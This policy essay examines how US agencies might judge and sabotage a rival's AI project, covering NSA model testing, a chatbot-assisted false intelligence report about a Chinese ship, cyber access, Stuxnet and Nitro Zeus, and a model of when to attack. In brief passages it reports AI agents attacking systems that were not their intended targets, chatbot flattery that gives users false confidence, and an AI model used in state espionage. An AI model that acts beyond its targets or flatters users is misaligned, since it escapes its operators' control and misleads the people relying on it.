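Judging an unseen model takes people who know how such models are built, many of whom work for companies. The NSA has used AI for years, but its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on 27 August 2026 that the agency was trying to acquire newer systems faster because of the pace of improvement. He said it wanted "access to all the models". Bennet (2026), in *Tim Kosiba*, reports that the agency was in talks with leading developers about voluntary testing. An executive order in June had directed national security agencies to develop classified methods for identifying AI systems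 good enough at hacking to need closer scrutiny.

The NSA might use a model through a company's own service, run it on government computers, or use it to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had given the agency a model before its public release. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the NSA's role in the testing programme as key.

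Testing American models could help the NSA judge foreign ones indirectly. Analysts who know what an American system could do at each stage, and how much computing it needed, can compare that with a Chinese data centre. The programme covers few Chinese models directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the government's review exempts open models, including many from Chinese firms. A senior executive at a company briefed on the policy said the exemption made no sense, because open models can be just as dangerous.

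The programme may also be less voluntary than it sounds. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he calls the NSA the only federal agency capable of testing the best ones. These claims come from one outlet, which names no sources.

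According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Department of Commerce. One would expect the NSA to know more about cryptography than any company, but the news "spooked" the agency. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

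In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They also said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The NSA may have discovered the same weaknesses earlier and kept them secret. Even so, private companies now hold knowledge that a few government agencies would once have had almost to themselves.

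AI companies weaken the agencies' monopoly on expertise. The Kaiser had nobody outside the general staff who could tell him whether the army could turn east. A president who hears that China is twelve months from AGI can ask the heads of several companies whether that pace is plausible and what signs to look for. Their engineers would know more about both questions than most people in the agencies.

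Company engineers would be less useful on the rest of the estimate. Most of them do not see secret intelligence about China, so they could judge whether a claim was plausible but not whether it was true. Their employers also have their own interests. In the joint statement, the two companies pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs" and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That may well be right, but if VandeHei's account is accurate, the administration had asked these companies to pause that kind of research. A company that wants to avoid a pause has a reason to describe foreign competitors as close behind. Its interest in sabotage is more mixed, because an attack might cripple a Chinese competitor but could also bring retaliation against its own data centres.

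Companies may also be reluctant to contradict the government. The executive who criticised the exemption for open models would not be quoted for fear of angering administration officials, and the Inquirer reports that many in the industry feel the same way. A company that needs the NSA's approval for its next model might hesitate to tell the president that the agency's estimate is wrong.

For now the companies look more like another adviser with a stake in the answer than an independent check. Their warnings about cryptography also went to the NSA, which can combine the companies' information with intercepts they never see. That may have strengthened the agency's position within the government. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of a civilian department, received the same warnings. With enough staff and access to the secret evidence, it could offer a second opinion.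 The president would still need someone able to choose between the two opinions. Russia had no such person in 1914, when its planners disagreed about where to attack.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode that September in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources. An analyst at a special operations command had written the false report. Raw Story's summary of the CNN story, *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), identifies the command as Special Operations Command Pacific.

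The analyst had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on classified and public information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, which retells CNN's account, the analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to format the report, and sent it up the chain of command. The report looked like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate.

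Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes passages of CNN's story in which two sources describe armed personnel preparing to board the ship. One of them and another source say that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the operation, and found that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

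One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

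The remark about war is one person's judgment, and a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic protest. But if CNN's sources are right, one analyst's unverified claim mobilized aircraft and a boarding party before anyone with the authority to stop them asked where the claim came from. The sources also said similar errors had happened before and the military had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets. US officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different safety standards.

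AI use in this work is likely to grow. In a strategy published in January 2026, the Pentagon aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at every classification level. In *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the NSA's cybersecurity chief predicts that tasks that now take days or weeks will go "much faster". Kosiba has said that the agency's use of AI will always require a human to "double-, triple-check" the results and ensure that they comply with the law. In the case of the ship, however, a human had read the chatbot's answer and passed it on.

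Research on chatbot users suggests why such checks can fail. A Wharton study described in Defense One (2026) found that people using language models spend less and less time examining the results. Users relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that chatbots' flattery gives users false confidence. Trained analysts may be more careful than the people in these studies, but they may also be working under wartime pressure. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* similarly warns that AI in the systems supporting nuclear decisions may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive.

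A claim about a rival AI project would be harder to check than a claim about a ship's cargo. Investigators can inspect the hold or compare the manifest with other records, but a claim about an unreleased model may depend on one source whom nobody else can question. An estimate of a foreign AI programme would normally take longer to write than a wartime report and involve more people, who would have more chances to catch a mistake. They would lose many of those chances if the government believed it had only days to act.

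Agencies can also fail to use correct information they already have. In late February 2026, a missile strike on a school in Iran killed an estimated 120 children. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated DIA intelligence that did not show the school, according to Air Force Times. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that investigators also found that an intelligence analyst's note had been missed and that systems did not share information. In an AI crisis, agencies might similarly miss an analyst's warning that the chips China was stockpiling were for a cloud service.

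## Who has access to a rival's systems, and how fast it is lost

A president who believed a rival was months from a breakthrough, and wanted to stop it without bombing anything, would depend on the access American operators already had to the rival's computers. An air force can aim a missile at a building it has never attacked, but a cyber unit needs a way into the computers, an understanding of what they do and tools that work on them, which can take years to get.

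The Obama administration addressed this problem in *Presidential Policy Directive PPD-20*, a secret order of October 2012 that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked the next year. The directive warned that offensive operations might take "considerable time and effort" if access and tools for a target did not already exist. Obama therefore told agencies to identify potential targets of national importance in advance, and to build and maintain the means of attacking them. According to Truthout, he told the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and the head of the CIA to name the targets. The first Trump administration replaced the directive in 2018. It is not publicly known whether any later list includes an AI laboratory.

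Most of the work in a cyber operation is what armed forces call preparation of the environment. This is military activity, carried out before any decision to fight, that makes a later operation possible.

### How long preparation takes

Timothy Neslony, a retiring Air Force officer who spent twenty years in offensive cyber operations, recalls special forces asking his unit to locate a kidnapped American aid worker within half an hour. "In cyber, 30 minutes might as well be 30 seconds," he writes in *Cyber Operations Aren’t Slow — Our Thinking Is* (2026). Operations that could help in a crisis if done within hours usually take weeks or months. Even when operators already have access to an adversary's network, that access is fragile and often unusable when they need it.

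Neslony blames the organisation more than the technology. US Cyber Command has about 6,200 people in its main force, but by his count only a few dozen can both build tools and adapt them during an operation. The rest rely on tools that those few and the NSA's engineers have already built. He disputes the analyst Lennart Maschmeyer's view that an operation can have at most two of speed, control and intensity. He thinks the command could respond in minutes with better training, more automation and authority delegated to operators.

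This is convincing for hostage rescues, where finding one person may be enough. But Neslony makes an exception for operations against well-defended targets, such as the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, and agrees that these take months or years to develop. A leading AI laboratory in a hostile country would almost certainly be well defended too.

Cardon and Harry (2026), in *The Missing Grammar of Cyber Operations*, warn commanders against treating entry to a network as an achievement in itself. Edward Cardon led Army Cyber Command, and Charles Harry worked at the NSA for fourteen years. They want planners to start with the function they need to disrupt, then work out which people and processes sustain it, and only then ask which computers matter. Knocking an AI company's public website offline would achieve almost nothing. Even stopping a training run might delay the developer by only a few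 days if it had saved its progress elsewhere.

Political leaders may expect more than operators can provide. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian for cyber policy, said in September 2026 that demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply we have". *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) reports that she called the past year the year cyber entered the limelight. One reason was the operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, during which the power failed. President Trump attributed the blackout to a cyberattack, though outside experts said the visible physical attacks alone could explain it. A leader who believes that cyber operators blacked out a capital may assume they can do the same to a laboratory at short notice.

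### One access, two uses

An operator who can read a laboratory's test results has already done much of the work needed to damage its systems. Obama's directive connected the two activities by defining intelligence collection to include gathering information "that can be used for future operations". The same operators might first measure a rival's progress and later receive an order to stop it, without having to break in again.

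*Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton* (Sutton, 2026), testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, describes Chinese hackers' activity in American infrastructure as a shift from espionage towards preparation for a future conflict, in which China could disrupt military logistics and delay deployments. General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, likewise told senators that Chinese operators were embedding themselves in infrastructure to "pre-position for attack".

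American officials have assumed the worst about intruders in water companies, partly because these companies have few secrets worth stealing, so an intruder who stays probably wants to be able to break something. An AI laboratory has many secrets, so Chinese investigators who found American code in one would have to consider whether the Americans were measuring progress, stealing a model or preparing to wreck it. The first two would be ordinary espionage. The investigators might still assume the worst, with less evidence than the American officials had.

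### How access disappears

An intruder can lose access without ever being noticed when the target installs an update, replaces a server or changes its passwords. For example, if a laboratory moves to newer encryption because of the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced, it may unknowingly shut out a spy who relied on the old kind.

Defenders may also find the intruder, or the intruder may reveal the access by using it. Cardon and Harry describe attacks as "expenditures of access", because an attack can expose the attacker's tools and cause the victim to close the opening. They argue that a commander should ask whether the result is worth the options it uses up, and that waiting is sometimes best. Waiting is also risky, because it gives defenders more time to notice the intruder.

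Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev of the University of Michigan named these risks in a mathematical model of when to attack. According to the university's *University researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack*, a cyber weapon has stealth if it is likely to stay hidden when its owner uses it, and persistence if the weakness it relies on is likely to stay hidden when the owner holds it back. The less persistent the weapon, the sooner its owner should use it, but The Conversation summarises the model as favouring patience when the consequences of an attack are serious.

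Nobody has published reliable figures on how long government hackers keep their access to well-defended targets. AI laboratories may be especially hard to stay inside because they change their hardware and software often. But Sutton testified that two Chinese groups, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, stayed in American networks even after investigators had discovered them. Those groups had spread across infrastructure with many owners, some of whom probably had little money for security. A single laboratory that suspected a foreign government of spying on its most valuable project could respond much faster. Still, the two groups' persistence is a reason to doubt any claim that access will certainly be lost within weeks.

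### One officer for the NSA and Cyber Command

In the United States, the officer who commands the military's cyber forces also runs the National Security Agency (NSA), which has much of the access those forces need. This arrangement is called the dual-hat. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command in 2009, and it began work the next year at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA is based. The NSA lent it people, equipment and money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026). Cyber Command has since become a full combatant command, and the 2027 budget request includes $4.1 billion for it, but its commander still directs the NSA.

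In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, Rudd (2026) told the Senate Armed Services Committee in April that leading both the NSA and Cyber Command lets him "make and execute decisions at the speed of war". The NSA collects intelligence, supports troops in combat and oversees the security of the government's most sensitive systems, and its work overlaps with Cyber Command's in many areas. If the NSA wanted to keep listening to a network that Cyber Command wanted to disable, Rudd could decide himself. Two separate leaders might have to take the dispute to the defense secretary or the White House.

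Many people who have studied the question agree with him. A review under President Biden found "substantial benefits" in keeping the two posts together, and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has argued that each organisation does its job better because of the other. Republicans and Democrats in Congress support the arrangement. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that Congress has barred a split until certain conditions are met. For instance, each organisation must have its own strong command-and-control systems, and Cyber Command must be able to develop or buy the capabilities it needs.

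One person still leads both Cyber Command and the NSA, partly because separating the posts would be difficult. Trump tried to separate them at the end of his first term, and advisers considered it again before his second. The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader* reports that by about September 2025 senior officials had dropped the idea. They believed a separation would take up to three years and rebuilding the two organisations another three. Their reluctance suggests that Cyber Command, fifteen years after its creation, still relied heavily on the NSA.

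Critics told The Record that Cyber Command takes resources the NSA needs, that a uniformed officer should not run the world's largest spy agency, and that the two jobs are too much for one person. Neslony, drawing on his experience, thinks Cyber Command is slow because it inherited the NSA's way of working, which rewards patience and allows operations to unfold over months or years. If he is right, the dual-hat arrangement speeds up decisions at the top but may have helped slow the operations. Rudd gives no example in his statement of a decision that two separate leaders would have made too late.

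In a crisis over AI, the greater concern is that one officer would control so much of what the president learned. The NSA might supply an intercepted message suggesting that a Chinese laboratory was near a breakthrough. It might also hold the access to that laboratory, and Cyber Command would know whether an attack could work. Rudd, as head of both, would be responsible for the intelligence, the access and the assessment of the attack. He might favour an attack because his command had prepared one, or oppose it to protect a valuable source. Either way, the people best able to contradict him would be his subordinates.

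The president would have some protection. Other agencies collect intelligence on China, and Sutton's civilian office in the Pentagon supervises cyber policy, although it has no authority over operations. But neither could easily check whether access to a particular system still worked. At his confirmation hearing in January, Rudd called the dual-hat arrangement "a very effective construct" and promised to keep reviewing it, MeriTalk reported. It would be better for someone who did not hold both jobs to do the review.

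Rudd is now also reorganising the NSA. In September 2026 he gave it thirty days to replace its directorates with five "mission centers", for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reports that the agency's best-known hacking group, Tailored Access Operations, will probably belong to the global intelligence centre. A Chinese AI project could concern at least three centres, each with its own chief. Disagreements among the chiefs might expose doubts about the evidence or the access, provided those doubts reached someone other than Rudd. The reorganisation's effect on the NSA's relationship with Cyber Command is still unclear.

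### The sabotage of Natanz

The best-known sabotage through secretly prepared access is the attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz with the computer worm Stuxnet. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted responsibility. Talking Points Memo's *Obama Orders U.S. To Draw Up Overseas Target List For Cyber-Attacks* notes that American press reports, citing senior intelligence sources, named both countries. David Sanger of *The New York Times* published the fullest account of the decisions in June 2012, based on interviews with anonymous American, European and Israeli officials.

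According to Sanger, President George W. Bush approved the operation in 2006, before Cyber Command existed. General James Cartwright had set up a small cyber unit inside Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces, and he and intelligence officials brought Bush the idea. Bush's other choices were poor because he had little credibility after the invasion of Iraq to accuse another country of seeking nuclear weapons, and his administration had repeatedly concluded that air strikes would inflame the region further.

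The operators first spent months learning how the plant's equipment worked. The NSA and an Israeli military intelligence unit then developed the worm together. They tested it on centrifuges like Iran's that Libya had handed over when it abandoned its own nuclear programme. Israel shared its knowledge of Natanz, and the Americans hoped that working together would also persuade the Israelis not to bomb the plant. The first attacks came in 2008, about two years after Bush approved the operation.

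Preparation may have begun even earlier. In 2019 the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported that the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service for help in 2004. The Dutch recruited an Iranian engineer, who supplied information about the plant and later helped get the worm inside. If this is right, at least five agencies from three countries took part, and preparation began about four years before the first attack.

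Bush urged his successor to continue the programme. Obama did, and Sanger describes him meeting regularly with advisers to review the results and approve the next step. In the summer of 2010 the worm spread to computers outside Iran, where security researchers found it. Obama asked his advisers whether to stop, and decided to go on. The officials who would carry out the operation had proposed it, much as the staffs of 1914 drew up their own plans. But the two presidents had years to question it and several chances to call it off.

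Sanger reported that the final attacks temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of about 5,000 working centrifuges. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, had already inferred a similar number from inspectors' reports, which showed that Iran had replaced about 1,000 machines. But they placed the losses in late 2009 or early 2010, months before the attacks Sanger described, so the number of centrifuges disabled is more certain than which attack disabled them.

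The delay to Iran's programme is harder to establish. Officials in the Obama administration, who had run the operation and had an interest in its success, put it at eighteen months to two years. Sceptics inside and outside the government pointed out that enrichment had soon recovered. In 2013 the researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued that the attack had done little lasting harm and might have helped Iran by making it more careful. If governments could not agree on the delay at a plant that international inspectors regularly visited, they would have more trouble measuring the effect of sabotage on a secret AI project.

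Natanz also suggests that an attack does not always use up an access at once. According to The Conversation, the worm stayed hidden for nearly seventeen months, during which, Sanger reported, the Iranians blamed faulty parts and their own engineers. Axelrod and Iliev classed Stuxnet as stealthy but not very persistent, and Gizmodo quotes their conclusion that its owners should have used it as soon as possible, which is "pretty much what happened". This is a weak test of their model, because they inferred how high the stakes were partly from the attackers' behavior.

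A government hoping to repeat the Natanz operation against an AI laboratory would be trying to work faster, against a target that changes more often. Iran used the same basic centrifuge design for years. Preparations for Natanz may have taken four years, and an AI developer might replace its chips, software and training methods in that time.

### Whether AI shortens the preparation

American forces hope that AI will let them prepare operations faster. Cyber Command requested $5 million for using AI in cyber operations in 2026, its first year of dedicated AI funding, and $138 million for 2027, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). The 2027 figure is still only about 3 per cent of the command's total request. Rudd's statement to the Senate mentions a five-year plan, an AI task force in the unit that counters foreign hackers,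 and pilot projects that are already affecting operations. But one command official told Matishak, "Everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing."

Rudd has also set up a joint task force to bring commercial models onto the most classified networks of the NSA and Cyber Command. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, citing Politico, reports that a Cyber Command officer will lead the task force and that NSA specialists will provide most of the technical knowledge. The immediate reason was the arrival of models that could find security flaws faster than the best human hackers.

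The Army is building teams of AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that an Army task force has "mapped out" a complete network protection team of agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, told DefenseScoop that creating and training agents was now the fastest way to add to his workforce. He also expects the Army will never have enough computing power. In April he had said that AI he expected to take twelve to eighteen months had already arrived, but he was discussing an exercise about defence, as Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports.

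The Army also has offensive plans. For *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) obtained documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, an early-stage programme that Army Cyber Command had described to possible contractors. The Army wants agents that can move through an adversary's systems on their own and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling them temporarily or permanently. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that this was "incredibly dangerous" because AI systems have already knowingly attacked systems that were not their intended targets. If an agent used against a rival's AI project damaged the wrong network, it could start the wider conflict that its operators had hoped to avoid.

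Commanders say people will stay in charge. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then Cyber Command's chief AI officer, told Axios that the command would "never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool" (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026). In the Army, human commanders still decide which risks the agents may take, according to TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs*. These assurances are consistent with the Army's documents if a person approves each mission and the agent chooses the steps. They also mean human approval will still take time.

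Some evidence suggests that AI can speed up the search for a way in. Senator Mark Warner, citing a briefing by Rudd, said that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours during an authorised test. Booz Allen, a contractor that sells cyber services to the government, repeats the claim in its magazine but notes that a US official confirmed only that the model had found weaknesses quickly. Exploiting a weakness takes much more than finding it. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its AI for 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a spying campaign. The hackers targeted about thirty organisations but got into only a few.

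After breaking into a rival's systems, operators preparing sabotage still have to learn how the rival's project works, build something that will disrupt it, test the result and get approval. Neslony thinks AI agents could handle reconnaissance and choose the tools, but he is proposing a reform and offers no measurements. Sutton, in her testimony, more modestly expects AI to take over lower-risk work and free skilled operators for the difficult tasks.

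Defenders also have AI. In September 2026 the news site that published Matishak's article reported that Microsoft had listed nearly 1,000 flaws in one monthly round of fixes. If AI helps everyone find flaws faster, intruders may get in sooner but also lose their access sooner. A developer of frontier AI would have some of the best tools for checking its own networks. AI might therefore shorten preparation while giving leaders less time to use the access their operators had prepared.

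### When the fear of losing access favours attack

The prospect of losing access to a rival's systems could push a government towards attacking early. Suppose that a way into those systems has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each month. The chance that it still works after six months is 53 per cent (0.9^6). If the government has three ways in that fail independently, the chance that at least one still works after six months is 90 per cent.

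Now suppose that the government must either attack today or wait six months. If it waits, it will learn for certain whether the rival project is dangerous, and will still have time to stop it if an access survives. Five quantities matter:

- *q* is the chance that the danger is real.
- *s* is the chance that an attack works.
- *p* is the chance that at least one access survives the wait.
- *L* is the loss from a dangerous project that nobody stops.
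- *C* is the cost of attacking, including retaliation.

By waiting, the government avoids attacking a harmless project, which saves *C* with probability 1 − *q*. But if the danger is real and the access disappears, it gives up an attack that might have worked. Waiting is better when

*C*(1 − *q*) > *q* × *s* × (1 − *p*) × *L*.

The table uses *q* = 0.3, *s* = 0.6 and *L* = 10*C*, and gives both sides of the inequality as multiples of *C*. In the last row, the three accesses also share a 5 per cent monthly risk of failing together, for instance because the laboratory moves to new computers, though each access taken individually is as likely to survive as before.

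| What the government holds | Chance that an access survives six months | Saved by waiting | Lost by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One access | 53% | 0.70 | 0.84 | Attack now |
| Three independent accesses | 90% | 0.70 | 0.19 | Wait |
| Three accesses with a shared risk | 72% | 0.70 | 0.50 | Wait |

On these numbers, the government does better to attack now if it has only one way into the rival's systems, even though it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the project is harmless. If it has three, it should wait, although nothing about the rival has changed.

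The one-access result is fragile because it depends on the assumption that a government which discovers a real danger suffers the losses from attacking even if its access has gone, perhaps because it tries anyway and fails. If it suffers them only when it still has an access, the loss avoided by waiting rises to *C*(1 − *pq*). One access then gives almost a tie, 0.841 against 0.843, while three still clearly favour waiting, by 0.73 to 0.19.

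Other changes make more difference. If the chance of real danger is 10 per cent instead of 30, waiting is much better even with only one access, and attacking now is worse than doing nothing. The same is true if the project would do only twice as much harm as attacking, as it might when the rival has nuclear weapons. The length of the wait matters too. At the original numbers, with one access, waiting is better if it would last up to four months, and attacking now is better if it would last five or more.

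The most generous assumption is that waiting reveals the truth. The access needed for an attack might also be the government's best source on the rival's project, so losing it could leave leaders unable to attack and unsure whether they needed to. An attack might also destroy that source, which is one reason an intelligence agency may resist it.

A president would depend on other people for these numbers. Company engineers and rival agencies could challenge the 30 per cent chance of danger, but hardly anyone outside the NSA and Cyber Command could challenge the estimates of how long the access would last or whether the attack would work. An officer who sincerely believed that the access had an 80 per cent chance of surviving each month, instead of 90, would make the case for acting much stronger, and the president could not easily show that he was wrong.

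### The difference from a railway timetable

A president who is told that access to a rival's system may be gone in a month would be as poorly placed to check that warning as Russian ministers were to check their generals' warnings in July 1914. But the generals' staffs were describing railway schedules they had written themselves, and another trained officer with the same papers could have found their mistakes. Whether access survives depends on what the rival does next, so even the operators can offer only a probability, and one success or failure will not show whether their estimate was sound.

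Delay also did more direct harm in 1914, when Joffre reckoned that France would lose territory for each day it waited. A government that loses access to a foreign laboratory loses a way to attack, but its own territory and forces are no less safe. It can still look for another way in, protect its own AI projects or negotiate. Its leaders should therefore be less hurried than the ministers of 1914, unless they are convinced that the rival's success would be fatal and that only sabotage can prevent it.

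Mobilisation also alarmed neighbours into preparing for war. Access to a rival's systems causes no such reaction while it stays secret, so two governments could hold access to each other's laboratories for years without a crisis. But a government that finds an intruder in its most important AI project when relations are already bad may conclude that an attack is close, and use its own access to the rival's systems before losing it.

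In the example, extra accesses give leaders time to wait, but they also make the rival more likely to discover an intrusion. The chance of losing a single access within six months is 47 per cent. With three independent accesses, the chance of losing at least one in that time is 85 per cent. Some of those losses would come from routine updates that the rival never connects with spying, but from the others it would learn that someone had been inside its systems.

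## Who writes the plans

A headquarters other than Cyber Command or the NSA would probably write the plan for attacking a rival's laboratory, however much those two knew about it. The American armed forces divide planning among several commands, and a draft passes through many offices before anyone approves it. A president is therefore better protected than the Kaiser was against having to rely on a single staff with a single plan. But reviewers mostly work on what the drafters give them, and they cannot easily add an option that nobody has developed.

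### From written guidance to an approved plan

Planning starts with instructions from civilians. Since 1986 the law has required the defense secretary, with the president's approval, to give the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff written guidance for contingency plans. The president also approves the Unified Command Plan, which sets out the duties of each combatant command. These commands are the headquarters that would run a war, and each covers either a region or a function such as cyber operations. The chairman, who advises the president but commands no forces, turns the guidance into specific tasks for the commanders.

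A command's staff then follows a standard sequence. Officers study the task, write down the assumptions they have to make and sketch several courses of action. They war-game each one against the enemy's likely response and compare the results, and the commander chooses which course to develop. The product can be as brief as an estimate that outlines a few options. The fullest version, an operation plan, lists the units, their supplies and the order in which they would travel, and is the nearest modern equivalent of a mobilisation timetable.

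The commander discusses the draft with the secretary or other senior civilians while developing it. The Joint Staff, which works for the chairman, sends it to the armed services, other commands and defence agencies. Their reviewers assess whether the plan would achieve its aim, whether the forces for it exist and whether the likely losses and expense are acceptable. The under secretary for policy, a civilian, also reviews it, and the secretary personally approves the most important plans. In nuclear planning, however, civilians have sometimes missed important details.

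A detailed plan used to take up to two years, and in 2005 the Pentagon set out to cut that to one year. A plan based on an AI developer's buildings might stay usable that long, but one based on its software would probably be out of date before the defense secretary approved it. In a crisis, commands complete the same steps in days or weeks, usually by adapting a plan they already have.

### Which commands would share the work

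No public document assigns anyone the job of planning against a rival AI project. The published duties of the commands and the CIA suggest how they would divide the work if the rival were China. The right-hand column is inference.

| Body | Public responsibility | Likely part in a plan against a Chinese AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Indo-Pacific Command | Runs American operations in Asia and the Pacific | The overall plan, and the defence of Taiwan, Japan and American bases against retaliation |
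| Cyber Command | Operates against foreign computer networks | Disruption of the project's computers, and estimates of how long it would last |
| Strategic Command | Runs the nuclear forces, including long-range bombers | Bombers for a strike, and deterrence of a nuclear response |
| Northern Command | Defends the United States itself | Protection of American data centres |
| CIA | Carries out covert action when the president orders it | A separate proposal for secret sabotage |

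Indo-Pacific Command also coordinates planning on China across the armed forces. Its commander can bring the other commands together but cannot give them orders, so a serious disagreement would go to the secretary. This coordinating role is useful when one officer runs both the NSA and Cyber Command, because a commander whose ships and bases would probably suffer the first retaliation has good reason to ask how reliable the access is and what happens if the attack fails.

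An option for attacking Chinese AI might first appear inside an existing plan. Indo-Pacific Command has reportedly kept a plan for war over Taiwan for many years, and its officers could add data centres to the target list without anyone deciding to prepare for preventive action. A president who later asked for a way to stop a Chinese AI project might receive part of that plan, possibly including attacks on radars and missile bases that would make sense only if the war had already begun. German ministers had a similar problem in 1914, when their army could not fight Russia without also attacking France.

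The CIA's main instrument would be covert action, which in American law means activity intended to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. Proposals for covert action go to the president through the National Security Council staff, need the president's written approval, and do not pass through the Joint Staff's review of war plans.

The CIA's separate route made a great difference in September 2001, when the Pentagon had no plan ready for a war in Afghanistan. In *Bush at War* (2002), the journalist Bob Woodward describes the options the military offered four days after the attacks: cruise missiles, cruise missiles and bombers, or both with troops, whose role officers had not yet worked out. The CIA proposed a plan based on its contacts with Afghan militias fighting the Taliban, and President Bush approved it within days. A CIA team landed in Afghanistan on 26 September,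 more than three weeks before the first Army special forces team.

The CIA got its way without having to block anyone else's plan, because it had the contacts and a developed idea when the president wanted to act, and the military had neither. In a crisis over AI, Cyber Command or the CIA could be in the same position if it were the only body that had prepared an option short of war.

### The scale of Nitro Zeus

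In February 2016 David Sanger and Mark Mazzetti reported in *The New York Times* that the United States had prepared an enormous cyberattack on Iran, code-named Nitro Zeus, in case nuclear talks failed and a war followed. Alex Gibney's documentary *Zero Days* had uncovered the plan, and the reporters interviewed military and intelligence officials who had taken part. The attack would have disabled Iran's air defences, its communications and important parts of its power grid.

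The officials said that at its height the planning involved thousands of military and intelligence staff and cost tens of millions of dollars. Operators placed implants in Iranian networks years before anyone had to decide whether to use them. The White House saw the planning as urgent because it thought Israel might well bomb Iran's nuclear sites and draw the United States into the fighting, and it wanted President Obama to have alternatives to a full-scale war.

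Intelligence agencies meanwhile developed a much narrower plan to put a computer worm into Fordo, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain, and ruin its computer systems. Obama could have ordered this as a covert operation to set back the nuclear programme without a war. The Pentagon's plan, Nitro Zeus, was suited to a war that had already started. The Pentagon shelved it after Iran carried out its side of the 2015 nuclear agreement.

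The figures come from anonymous officials, and nobody has published the plan. If they are roughly right, Nitro Zeus weakens the idea that staffs prepare such plans without a president's knowledge, because the White House wanted this one and knew why. It also shows how large the preparations for an attack can grow while diplomats are still negotiating. Had Iran found the implants then, it could reasonably have doubted that Washington wanted a deal.

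A plan to disrupt one AI laboratory would need far fewer people than Nitro Zeus. But if planners also had to stop China from retaliating, the task would be much bigger than Nitro Zeus, and the target would be a country with nuclear weapons.

### What Congress has asked the Pentagon to prepare

For AI, the public record contains a committee and a proposal, both from Congress. Section 1535 of the defence act for 2026 told the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, has the full text under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* describes the members as "top brass". The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee,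 and the other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, several under secretaries and the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

Most of the committee's work concerns the Pentagon's own use of AI more advanced than any that exists. The committee must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI and how they would affect commanders. It must also assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and develop "options and counter-artificial intelligence strategies to defend against such use", meaning an enemy's use of AI. Congress did not clearly ask for options to stop an enemy from building that AI, though a lawyer could argue that this is the best defence.

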